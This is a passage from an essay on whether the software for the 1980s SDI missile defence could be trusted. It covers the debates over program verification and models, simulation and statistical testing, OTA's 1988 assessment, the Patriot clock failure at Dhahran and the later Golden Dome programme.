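He also doubted that anyone would check the proof. Mathematicians had published plenty of faulty proofs, and the trustworthy ones tended to be short, polished and carefully read. A proof about SDI software would be enormous, and its author would probably be its only reader. Having a computer check the proof is a good answer to this objection. McCarthy (1989) wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that this had been the plan from the start, because everyone expected the proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand. The checking program might itself contain errors, but many projects can share it, so people can justify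 examining it very thoroughly. Machine checking still does not supply the missing specification.

Parnas's last worry was damage from enemy action. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and that proof made extremely unrealistic assumptions.

Hardware can fail without an enemy attack. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD computer. According to the National Security Archive, routine messages that should have shown 000 missiles launched began to show 002 or 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

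Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a critique of Smith, suggested that in such cases one could prove "either the hardware has failed or P", where P is what the system must do. When P fails, the operators know to call a hardware engineer instead of the programmers. This would have been some use in 1980, but it does not address Parnas's worry. Once an attacker has destroyed the first satellite, "the hardware has failed" is true, so the whole statement is true whatever the software does next. A useful guarantee would have to specify how well the defence performs after each kind of damage, and for that someone would need to know what kinds to expect.

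### Oranges and model aeroplanes

Ladkin disagreed with Smith mainly about what a model is. He granted that in a loose sense everyone who writes a specification is "building a model", but thought this uninteresting. To rule out verification in general, Smith needed the stronger claim that every program depends on a *facsimile*, a separate stand-in that resembles the real thing only in some ways. A small aeroplane in a wind tunnel is a facsimile of a large one, and the drug system's representation of a patient is a facsimile of the patient.

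Ladkin denied that all abstraction works like this, and gave the example of a bowl holding five oranges. On a view in the philosophy of mathematics that he took from Penelope Maddy, the number five is an observable feature of the bowl. Someone who counts the oranges and ignores their colour leaves a lot out but does not replace the bowl with an imitation. Similarly, the statement that a jacket is red stays true even if the speaker says nothing about its size or buttons. Smith had written that abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, and Ladkin complained that Smith gave no argument for this.

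He was right that leaving something out does not by itself make a description false. But software also needs general rules, and whether a rule is true often depends on what its author left out. The radar at Thule had received a strong echo, as reported, but the rule that a strong echo comes from something within 3,000 miles was false because the moon returned one too.

Another of Ladkin's objections applies George Berkeley's eighteenth-century criticism of John Locke to models. Locke, on a common reading, held that people perceive only ideas of objects and not the objects themselves. Berkeley replied that they could then never tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, Ladkin argued, if designers can access the world only through a model, they cannot judge whether the model is any good, and it is useless. If they have direct access, they can sometimes describe the world directly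 in the specification and do without the model.

People usually have something between the two options in this dilemma. They can compare a model with the world in particular places, by measuring or by waiting to see what goes wrong. After October 1960, the engineers knew that their model had omitted the moon, but they still did not know what else it omitted, as the satellites soon showed. Smith had allowed for this kind of access, giving the example of a factory robot that reaches for a wheel assembly and uses its force sensors to check whether its internal picture was accurate. He added that this kind of learning requires the chance to recover from small mistakes.

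Ladkin showed that verification can sometimes do everything people ask of it. The requirement to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is itself mathematical, so people can be sure they have stated it correctly. Smith's own remark about mathematics supports this. Verification can also apply to systems that involve people. A specification can take the form "if the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft will do such-and-such", though proving this would not show that the pilot will follow the manual. Ladkin mentioned that parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320 had been specified formally.

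Ladkin, however, conceded nearly all of Smith's argument about the systems that had alarmed Smith. He called requirements "the logical weak point" and wrote that, with a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system, it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend.

### Proof as applied mathematics

In 1989, Barwise and McCarthy each made Smith's point in less gloomy terms. A year earlier, the philosopher James Fetzer had started an angry public dispute by arguing that nobody could prove how a program would behave on a physical machine. Barwise (1989) tried to calm the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, which cites Smith's paper. He was a logician who had discussed these questions with Smith over the years.

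In Barwise's view, program verification is ordinary applied mathematics. An engineer proves a theorem about a mathematical model of a bridge, and the theorem applies to the bridge to the extent that the model fits it. The fit usually can't be proved, but people rely on the mathematics anyway because similar models have predicted well before. Barwise thought many quarrels came from the Fallacy of Identification, his name for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models.

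The mathematician Richard Dudley objected in a letter that the word "proof" still implies too much. One can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately, he wrote, without claiming to prove that the satellite will be in a particular small region at a future time. He also pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by omitting the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's claim that pure deduction could reveal all the consequences of running a program. Barwise replied that the claim was still ambiguous with those words, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them. Hoare's claim can be true if it refers to the description, but Fetzer's objection applies if it refers to the surroundings.

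Barwise then distinguished *program correctness* from *computer system correctness*. Program correctness means that a program carries out its intended algorithm. He was optimistic about this task because people build computers and have very good models of them. Computer system correctness means that the machine does its job in the world, which also requires a reliable model of the surroundings and the users. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users.

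His defence of applied mathematics depends on people being able to correct a model after it fails, a condition that missile defence does not meet. When a model leads people astray, he wrote, they hope the consequences are not serious and revise it. He acknowledged that with systems like air traffic control or SDI, people might not be able to go back and fix the model, because they might not be around.

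McCarthy, though optimistic about verification, drew much the same distinction. He borrowed two terms from the philosophy of language, where ordering someone to do something is an *illocutionary* act and getting them to do it is a *perlocutionary* one. A program can have both kinds of specification.

His example is a program that controls landings at an airport. Its illocutionary specification relates inputs to outputs: the program clears a plane to land only after it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely. That takes in assumptions about the world, which McCarthy listed:

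- The sensors detect correctly where the planes are.
- The radio links work.
- The pilots obey.
- The planes function properly.
- No planes are around that are not using the system.

He argued that one can also prove the perlocutionary specification, given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. This improves on Smith's diagram by showing what people can do about the right-hand side. They can write down the assumptions as premises and check each one. An airport can train its pilots, service its planes and close its airspace to unauthorized aircraft.

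The last assumption on the list failed at Thule because the moon was an object in the sky that was not part of the scheme. In missile defence, an enemy would try to break several of the assumptions at once. The assumption that aircraft follow instructions from the control tower, for example, would not hold for Soviet missiles. McCarthy's method would still list the assumptions that must be true, but nobody could ensure that they were.

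### Partial or inadequate?

Smith's argument does not show that models are always inadequate, though his remarks about violence and infinite richness suggest that he thought so. A model is adequate if it includes what matters for the job, even if it leaves out almost everything else. Smith more or less admitted this when he wrote that the early-warning model had failed "in a crucial and relevant way", as opposed to the countless harmless ways in which every model fails. He also accepted that some subjects, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport, are regular enough to model fairly well. A designer can also sometimes leave out detail safely by over-approximation, which means using a model that allows more behaviour than the real system can show.

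He did show that a proof about a program cannot establish that its model is adequate. None of the replies refutes this. Ladkin's exceptions are mainly mathematical tasks, Barwise held that the fit between model and world usually cannot be proved, and McCarthy's proof of safe landings assumes a theory of pilots that somebody has to check. One can prove that a simple model agrees with a more detailed one, for example that a rule of thumb about drug doses follows from a theory of the liver. But the theory of the liver is also a model, and someone still has to test it against real livers.

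Smith's answer about sleeping easily needs only this weaker result and the premise that there is no other good evidence for the model. That premise is false for many products. Smith mentioned that General Electric wanted to prove its washing machine software free of bugs. The company could also run the machines for months and check whether the clothes came out clean, and a proof would be worth having in addition to those tests. If models were always inadequate, the washing machine would be as untrustworthy as the missile shield, which is absurd.

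No proof supports Smith's prediction that there will always be another moonrise, but experience does, including the early-warning system's first ten months. The prediction doesn't specify how often such failures will happen or how bad they will be, and people need to know both before they can call a system trustworthy. In 1960 they found out by switching the radars on, and officers in Colorado had time to doubt the result. A missile defence would fight its first battle within minutes of an attack, so the evidence would have to come from somewhere else. Smith pointed out that a simulation could not supply it, because a simulation also runs on a model.

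## Could a system be trusted without ever being tested in real use?

People trusted large programs in 1985 mainly because they had already seen them work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared this with trusting a car. An engine that has started hundreds of times will probably start tomorrow, and one that starts on cold, rainy days should start on a mild one. Bowyer recounts that Parnas used a similar yardstick in the MIT debate, suggesting that people should be as confident in the missile defence as they are that their car will start. But the defence would have no such record of real use, because it would first be used in a nuclear war.

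### How software becomes reliable

New software contains errors. Users run into some of them, programmers fix those, and after enough rounds the remaining errors are rare or mostly harmless. According to OTA, AT&T's long-distance telephone network became highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. People who designed and maintained its switching systems at Bell Laboratories wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when AT&T first connected it, despite rigorous tests, and that the software had about one error per thousand lines when it was installed. Extensive testing and simulation could not find these errors. At the same rate, ten million lines of battle-management software would start out with about 10,000 errors.

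Most of the 10,000 would probably do little harm. But AT&T learned which errors mattered by carrying telephone calls, where failures were tolerable. In the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter, Barry Shein of Boston University retold stories from a friend who had been a software engineer at Bell in the 1970s. A failure might drop 25,000 calls at once, but each caller just cursed and redialled, and by then a backup was usually running. Together with the letter, this second-hand story makes it hard to believe McCarthy's claim that the telephone software worked well as soon as it went into operation.

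A missile defence could not be improved through real use, because it would probably be used only once and nobody would have time to repair it during the battle. Parnas wrote in a 1987 letter quoted by OTA, "Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before."

Experience with one program can support trust in a new one before it is used, provided that the new program does nearly the same job under nearly the same conditions. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described the programs that NASA used to work out which way a satellite was pointing. Each new satellite needed its own version, typically 50,000 to 125,000 lines long, which had to be ready before launch and work when controllers needed it. NASA's developers were confident that it would work because they started from a program that had worked for an earlier satellite, kept many of its parts and changed what the new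 sensors required.

The engineers behind SAFEGUARD, an American missile defence of the 1970s, had relied on similar reasoning. They could trace their system back through a series of interceptor missiles to the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against V-1 flying bombs. But the later systems had never been used in combat, and SAFEGUARD defended only a small area against missiles late in their flight. Nobody had built a defence that attacked missiles during the boost phase.

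### What simulation could add

Without experience from real use, the SDIO would have to rely on partial trials and simulation, and its spending reflected this. By June 1987 it had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. By OTA's count, $78 million of that was for simulations and better simulation technology, compared with less than $5 million for software verification.

Simulation is very good at finding some kinds of error. A program whose count of objects overflows at 32,768 will fail the first simulated attack with 40,000 objects, and the programmers can fix it the same day. The Eastport Study Group valued simulation because it can cover situations that would be expensive, provocative or impossible to stage. The panel thought simulation could largely, though not completely, replace traditional testing if done "with unprecedented thoroughness and finesse."

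Smith objected that people build simulations from the same kind of models as the program. Suppose the engineers at Thule had tested their radar software against a simulated sky. They would have included missiles, and probably meteors, since the Air Force's requirements mentioned those. They would have left out the moon, because if they had thought of it they would have dealt with it in the software, and so the program would have passed. A successful simulation shows only that the program works in the world its designers imagined. Smith found much the same limitation in proofs.

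This is less damaging if different people write the program and the simulator. The Eastport panel recommended several simulators, built by different groups, checked against one another and each validated independently. A second group might well have thought of the moon. But comparing simulators exposes only the assumptions their builders disagree on. If every group describes Soviet decoys from the same intelligence reports, any mistake in those reports will appear in every simulator.

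The usual way to find mistakes in a simulator is to check its predictions against the real world. OTA could not see how anyone would collect the data for this. It would require observations of many enemy missiles launching at once, the effect of nuclear explosions on sensors, and the countermeasures the enemy would choose. Surprises were common even without an enemy. The Eastport panel remarked that new sensors do not always behave as expected at first. OTA pointed out that nobody would license a pilot who had spent many hours in a flight simulator but had never flown an aeroplane.

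McCarthy replied that programmers could simulate battles even more complex and stressful than a real attack. This works for quantities that the designers already know about. If the software can handle 500,000 objects in a simulation, that is decent evidence that it can handle 300,000 in a war, so the designers don't need to know the exact number in advance. But adding more familiar decoys only makes the simulated battle harder, and doesn't show whether the software would recognise an unfamiliar one.

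### What would 3,000 successful battles show?

If the software has a fixed chance p of failing catastrophically in any one attack, and the outcomes of different attacks are independent, the chance of getting through n attacks without such a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5 percent of the time. It is the solution of

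(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 10 percent, and 300 put it below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if the software fails once. After a single successful trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent, so one success shows almost nothing.

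The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from Parnas, who suggested to OTA that one might trust software if the probability that an unacceptable flaw remained after testing was below that level. OTA noted that nobody had yet published data to support this measure of trustworthiness. The measure also differs slightly from a failure rate. A fatal flaw that only one attack in a million would trigger will almost certainly still be there after 3,000 clean trials, even though it hardly affects the failure rate.

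Three thousand trials is a manageable number. An intercontinental attack lasts about half an hour, so one simulator running in real time could run 3,000 trials in about nine weeks. If the number of trials were the only obstacle, the SDIO could have overcome it by buying more computers.

The bigger obstacle is that the trials must be representative. Testers have to draw them at random from the attacks the system might face, with each kind of attack appearing as often as it would in reality. According to OTA, estimating trustworthiness this way requires knowing the set of possible inputs and internal states and being able to recognise a catastrophic result. For missile defence, testers would have to understand the enemy's weapons and countermeasures and closely reproduce the conditions of a nuclear war.

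Some systems meet these conditions. OTA cited research from 1986 showing that testers can measure a program's failure rate with high confidence if they can describe its inputs in a statistically sound way. A telephone company can do this because its engineers can measure how many calls reach an exchange at each hour of the day, and the company decides what signals a telephone sends.

In a missile attack, the enemy would choose inputs to make the defence fail. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised the Pentagon, described one way to do this at a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985. According to an account in the Arms-Discussion Digest by Dave Caulkins, a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Garwin called it "anti-simulation". The Soviet Union could fire old boosters as decoys alongside its real missiles, and make the real missiles stagger in flight to look like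 the decoys. It could also put real warheads on a few decoys, so that the defence could not ignore the decoys even if it could identify them.

To see how this affects the rule of three, suppose one possible decoy design in 10,000 fools the software completely. Testers who try 3,000 designs at random have a 74 percent chance of missing it. If they miss it, they would report, correctly, that a randomly chosen design is very unlikely to defeat the system. But the enemy does not have to choose at random. If its engineers find the design that works, they can put it on every missile, and the failure rate in the war will be 100 percent.

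The simulated trials would not be independent either. If 3,000 battles run on one simulator with a mistaken model of decoys, the mistake affects all 3,000, and running more battles would not correct it.

Finally, p has to stay the same throughout, so the software can't change. OTA observed that failure data from before a modification do not apply to the modified component. Strictly speaking, the testers would have to restart their count from zero after each change. The United States would have to change the software in response to new Soviet weapons and countermeasures, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often the count restarted.

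### Testing the parts and inferring the whole

The Eastport Study Group accepted that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war. But America's offensive nuclear forces had never had one either, and the panel thought there were good reasons to trust those. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large force of those missiles to hit their targets, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's. The force also includes several types of weapon, so a Soviet countermeasure that defeated one would not defeat the rest.

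The panel wanted a defence that people could test one group of satellites at a time. Each small group would track missiles with its own sensors and choose its own targets, without waiting for detailed orders from a central computer. Because the groups would work independently, the panel reasoned that if each one worked in tests, testers could infer that the whole system would work too.

The panel estimated from preliminary simulations of the boost phase that looser coordination would reduce performance by only about 20 percent. OTA noted that the analysis and assumptions behind this figure were not available.

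The idea has merit because removing most of the interactions removes many of the errors that testing would miss. The panel pointed out that a computing system with complex interactions can seem to work perfectly under a light load and fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways nobody anticipated. Small trials are bad at revealing such failures.

Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist, was a member of the panel. In 1979 he had written a famous attack on program verification with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof by reading it, discussing it and using it in other work, and that nobody would do this with the long and tedious proofs that programs require. The panel did not expect verification to be sufficient for SDI either, and its answer to Parnas relied on design and testing instead.

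Lipton took the idea further than the panel did. In the Stanford debate he agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher design, and proposed having no central battle-management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat any message from another satellite as advice. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton said that even the KGB could write the program for one satellite.

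Two satellites may be independent in the sense that each can work without the other. But to predict the whole defence's performance from tests of single satellites, their failures must also be *statistically* independent, meaning that one satellite's failure does not make another's more likely.

Suppose there are 100 satellites and each works in 90 percent of its tests. If they fail for unrelated reasons, about 90 will work in an attack, and the chance that fewer than 75 will work is below 1 in 100,000. If the failures instead all have the same cause, such as a kind of decoy that appears in 10 percent of attacks and fools every satellite, then all 100 will work in 90 percent of attacks and none will work in the rest. Testing the satellites one at a time would show a 90 percent success rate in both cases, so it could not reveal whether the failures share a cause.

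Buying software from many companies makes a shared programming mistake less likely, but it does not help much with an unexpected decoy, and it would not prevent a nuclear explosion from blinding several satellites at once. The Eastport proposal responds well to the worry that the parts will interfere with each other, but it does almost nothing about the problem of the parts sharing a wrong model.

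The panel also had to keep some of the coordination. It wanted the system to predict in midcourse where the warheads were heading and thin out any concentration that would overwhelm the terminal defences in one area, which would substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. The panel admitted that this kind of coordination was difficult to test directly and that testers would have to rely on simulation. OTA added that sending fewer messages would not necessarily make the software much simpler, because the procedures for reliably exchanging a little tracking data are about as complicated as those for exchanging a lot.

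Another proposal was "in-line" testing, in which engineers would feed an imaginary attack to the sensors of a group of satellites already in orbit and simulate the effects of their weapons, while the satellites' real computers controlled the battle. This could expose hardware, timing and communications problems that a ground test would miss, but the testers would still have invented the attack.

### The public debates

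The MIT debate took place before the panel had published its report. Jacky, who was in the audience, writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that it attracted national press coverage. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, began by explaining what the system would have to do. Some of the audience laughed when he said that it would maintain a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Keeping many copies of the same data in agreement is hard even when the computers are not under attack.

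Parnas repeated the case from his essays. Joseph Weizenbaum, on the same side, focused on one part of it. Bowyer reports in *Video Review* that Weizenbaum argued it was impossible to write software for a system whose specifications nobody could know in advance.

Seitz, on the other side, argued for a hierarchy like a military chain of command. He said that engineers understood hierarchies well and that a hierarchy would divide the software into modules they could build and test separately. Danny Cohen, responding to Parnas's published papers, suggested that the software's size might even be an asset.

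Bowyer, who turned the debate into teaching material, summarized it as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." He thought that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. This seems a fair judgment of the debate but a little unfair to the panel, because its report did explain how a hierarchical design would help with testing, even if the explanation depended on a kind of independence that nobody could confirm.

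On 3 December, a Senate subcommittee heard Parnas and some of his critics. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, offered the telephone network as a precedent. According to the *New York Times* report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), he argued that perfect software was unnecessary because a large system could compensate for errors, and that the network as a whole was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that people had used the telephone system extensively and that it did not face an enemy trying to make it fail. He added that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones.

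At Stanford, he explained that the collection of satellites would still be a system even if nobody called it one, and somebody would have to deal with it as one. He thought the defence problem was so hard that the satellites would need to use all the information they could gather, which meant talking to each other. The disagreement is partly a factual one about how easy decoys are to recognise. A satellite can manage alone if they are easy to recognise, but otherwise it may need to compare its observations with those from other satellites, which brings back much of the complexity. Lipton thought that powerful enough computers on each satellite might make up for not having the other satellites' observations.

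Lipton cited the American banking system as a precedent, since it consisted of autonomous parts and worked reasonably well although nobody had ever tested it as a whole. Parnas answered with a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000, which carried the magnetic code of one bank and the name of another. The two banks' machines sent it back and forth for so long that the money was gone by the time a person noticed. Lipton replied that the banking system had not collapsed. This was true, but the banks had time to discover the trick and guard against it before the next one, whereas a missile defence would face all its enemy's tricks on the same day.

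McCarthy raised broader objections in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985). He wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, but Parnas's case did not depend on such a law. He argued more convincingly that many existing programs deal with emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that programmers know how to make these programs reliable. For example, nobody melts down a reactor to test its safety software. But engineers understand the physics of an overheating reactor fairly well and can study it in smaller experiments, and they face no opponent looking for gaps in the software.

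### Minuteman and Aegis

SDIO officials told OTA that the software problems would be manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the military had already deployed the Minuteman intercontinental missile and Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships, without testing them completely.

The examples show that governments deploy weapons they cannot fully test, but not that such weapons will work. OTA observed that both superpowers already based deterrence on nuclear forces that nobody had tested in operation.

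Minuteman is the weaker comparison, for the reasons the Eastport panel gave. The Air Force could fire one missile at a time and count the hits, and each missile would do much the same thing in a war. Its target would not disguise itself or release decoys during the flight. A missile defence designed around independent satellites would also have separate parts, but each would still have to deal with whatever the enemy sent.

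Aegis is a closer comparison to SDI because it has to respond quickly to an intelligent enemy. Its software came to about 2 million instructions, roughly a fifth of the usual estimate for SDI. The Navy considered it dependable enough to put into service, but OTA wrote in 1988 that Aegis had only operated under simulated and test conditions, so its success was not yet fully determined. Aegis was also an easier problem, since its designers did not have to spread the system across hundreds of satellites, make it work amid nuclear explosions or get everything right in its first battle. If Aegis failed in combat, the Navy might lose a ship, but it could then correct the software on the others.

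### The congressional assessment of 1988

Congress had asked OTA whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. The agency had no way to calculate an answer, so it asked why people trusted the large systems they already depended on, and whether the same reasons would apply to missile defence. It found seven reasons for that trust. The first five in the table below come from observing a system from the outside, and the last two come from knowing how it was designed and built.

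| Reason for trust | SDI | SAFEGUARD | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used and abused it extensively | No | No | Yes |
| Its environment is predictable | No | No | Yes |
| A failure costs little | No | No | Yes |
| Its requirements are stable | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its design is simple | Unknown | Uncertain | Yes |
| Its development was disciplined | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

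The two unknowns exist because nobody had designed the SDI software yet. They are also the only two reasons the programmers could have done much about. Good engineering might have produced a simple design and a disciplined project, but it could not have made the Soviet Union predictable or the consequences of a failed defence minor.

The table does not prove that the software would fail, because OTA did not weigh the seven reasons, and a system may be dependable even if not all of them apply. For example, NASA's satellite programs had not been used extensively when they first had to work. But they had good predecessors and a predictable environment, and SDI had neither.

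In Finding 7, its main judgement on software, OTA said that there might always be "irresolvable questions" about how dependable the software was and how much confidence to place in any estimate of its dependability. It saw a probability large enough to take seriously that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The system might not even pass the more realistic of its peacetime tests, because repairs after one test might introduce errors that made it fail the next. OTA thought that software engineering was improving too slowly to change this in the foreseeable future.

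The strength of the finding depends on what counts as a catastrophic failure. Parnas told OTA that a system has failed catastrophically if the country relies on it for defence and then discovers a major flaw that leaves the country defenceless. Charles Zraket, a defence expert writing in *Science*, held that a defence should look credible enough in peacetime that nobody would attack it, so on his view both deterrence and the software have to succeed. OTA kept its technical threshold of a 90 percent drop in performance, so a system meant to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer.

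This is a lenient standard. A defence that destroyed 1,500 of those warheads would meet it, even though 8,500 would get through. OTA therefore thought there was a serious chance that the system would do almost nothing.

OTA did not put a number on that chance. It extrapolated from experience with other large programs and wrote that any estimate of the software's dependability would be partly subjective, which applies to its own pessimistic estimate too. Although SDIO officials could reasonably say that OTA had not shown failure to be likely, they needed to show that it was unlikely, and OTA found no good technical way to do that.

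According to Finding 8, there was also no adequate model for developing, testing and maintaining software of this kind. The telephone network, air traffic control, SAFEGUARD and Aegis all differed from the proposed system in important ways. The United States had written missile-defence software only for terminal defence. A boost-phase defence would need technology untried in battle, and a midcourse defence would probably need more complex software than any existing system.

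Some of the developers OTA consulted were unsure whether the project was feasible but thought it worth trying. They would have started with the parts that engineers understood best, built the system in phases and tested each phase as realistically as possible. They were prepared to give up if they could not show that the result was trustworthy. OTA warned that this approach could be expensive, since the country would have to keep its other options open in the meantime.

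OTA also considered the possibility that an administration and Congress would decide to trust software that had passed every test anyone could devise in peacetime. They might argue that the defence existed mainly to deter an attack, and that Soviet uncertainty about whether it would work could be enough to do that, even if the United States was uncertain too. If deterrence succeeded, nobody would ever find out whether the software worked in battle. OTA thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable for a modest first phase, which would not change the strategic balance much.

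Parnas had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued at Stanford that the United States would keep its missiles because it could not trust the software, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the defence worked and plan accordingly. He thought the resulting Soviet decisions would be bad for the United States.

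## Where have tested and proved systems failed since?

The United States never built the missile shield debated in 1985, so the prediction about its software remains untested. It would have been hard to test anyway, because Parnas mainly held that nobody could have good grounds for confidence in the software, and a defence might work even without such grounds. The nearest evidence comes from smaller missile defences and from programs that people proved correct and then tested hard.

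### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery of Patriot interceptors protecting the air base there did not fire. Congress asked its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate, and they found that software was to blame. GAO's report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), gives enough detail to redo the arithmetic behind the failure.

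When a Patriot radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next. It then processed only the echoes from a limited area, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock stored the time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100... and never ends, much as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the error grew in proportion to the time on the clock.

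The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
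| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot lost its target once the shift reached 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. By the time the Scud arrived, the shift was five times that. (The distances imply a missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that the same report gives for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

A slow clock need not have affected the prediction, which depends only on the time since the last detection. If two readings are both a third of a second slow, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. A shift of hundreds of metres implies that the readings had different errors.

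The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. It expected the batteries to move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed in place and ran for days, against missiles more than twice as fast.

### What the field had already revealed

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's project office in Alabama received data pointing to the fault from recorders that Israeli crews had attached to their Patriots. The data showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach the 50 percent limit after 20 hours, but according to GAO the Army did not use the data to work out when the system would become useless. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run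 their systems for so long.

The Army corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't specify how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

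Parnas's argument about real use fits this history well. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, as it learned how Scuds flew and how crews used the system. The repair reached Dhahran 15 days after the first data on the fault, but an intercontinental missile attack would last about half an hour.

But Dhahran is weaker evidence about SDI than it looks, because the fault did not depend on anything the enemy did. Anyone who had left a Patriot running for four days in peacetime and measured its range gate would have found it, and the project office ran an endurance test of this kind afterwards. An SDI satellite would have been running for years before a war, so its operators would have had plenty of time to notice a drifting clock. Formal methods might also have helped, because proving that the range gate stays on target would have required stating a maximum running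 time, which could have gone into the crew's instructions.

Less can also be learned from real use if nobody records it. American commanders had portable data recorders but decided not to use them, because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. After the war the Patriot's project manager put its success rate against Scuds at 70 percent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. The United States therefore still could not say how often the Patriot had worked in the war.

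Other military systems of the time had problems like the Patriot's. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes ill-defined and changing requirements as a recurring problem. It also reports that some programmes tested their software against inaccurate models, and that some never tested the whole system together. One of its examples is the upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre, which was expected to be eight years late.

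### Interceptors in silos and a shield in orbit

The United States now keeps interceptors in silos in Alaska and California to stop a small number of long-range missiles. By the end of 2023 they had hit their targets in a little over half of roughly 20 staged attempts, and nobody had fired one in a real attack. This record gives a rough success rate for the conditions the testers chose, but not for decoys they did not think of. The system's modest purpose does make the problem easier, as Bowyer suggested it would, because a defender who expects only a few simple missiles can fire several interceptors at each.

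Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is much closer to Reagan's idea. It is meant to put sensors and a first layer of interceptors in orbit, and it has brought back the problem of battle-management software. Its command-and-control system was still in development in August 2026, when Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported that American forces overseas might eventually use it too.

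The first large-scale tests concentrated on this software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson as saying they were meant to validate the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Testing the software first is sensible because such programmes have often left the connections between parts until last. Such a trial can show that a satellite's track reaches the right interceptor in time, but it has the same limit as the partial trials that the Eastport panel proposed, because the testers still have to decide what the enemy does.

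People will have about as little room to intervene in Golden Dome as in the plans of the 1980s. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as a threat developed. The reason, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, is that the system has only seconds to assign interceptors to missiles, leave some missiles for later layers, and pick out decoys and debris. They call the decision-making software the least examined part of Golden Dome, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate, because they think it is the right programme.

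Senior military leaders also want artificial intelligence to play a key role in command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. AI may well speed up decisions and could replace the handwritten rules that Parnas disliked. But there are no recordings of an attack that has never happened, so a program that learns to recognise decoys has to learn from examples that somebody supplies.

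### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Evidence about proof comes from distributed systems. Some of the MIT audience laughed in 1985 at the phrase "consistent distributed database". Thirty years later, researchers had written programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and had proved them correct, at least for computers that fail only by crashing and networks that lose or delay messages.

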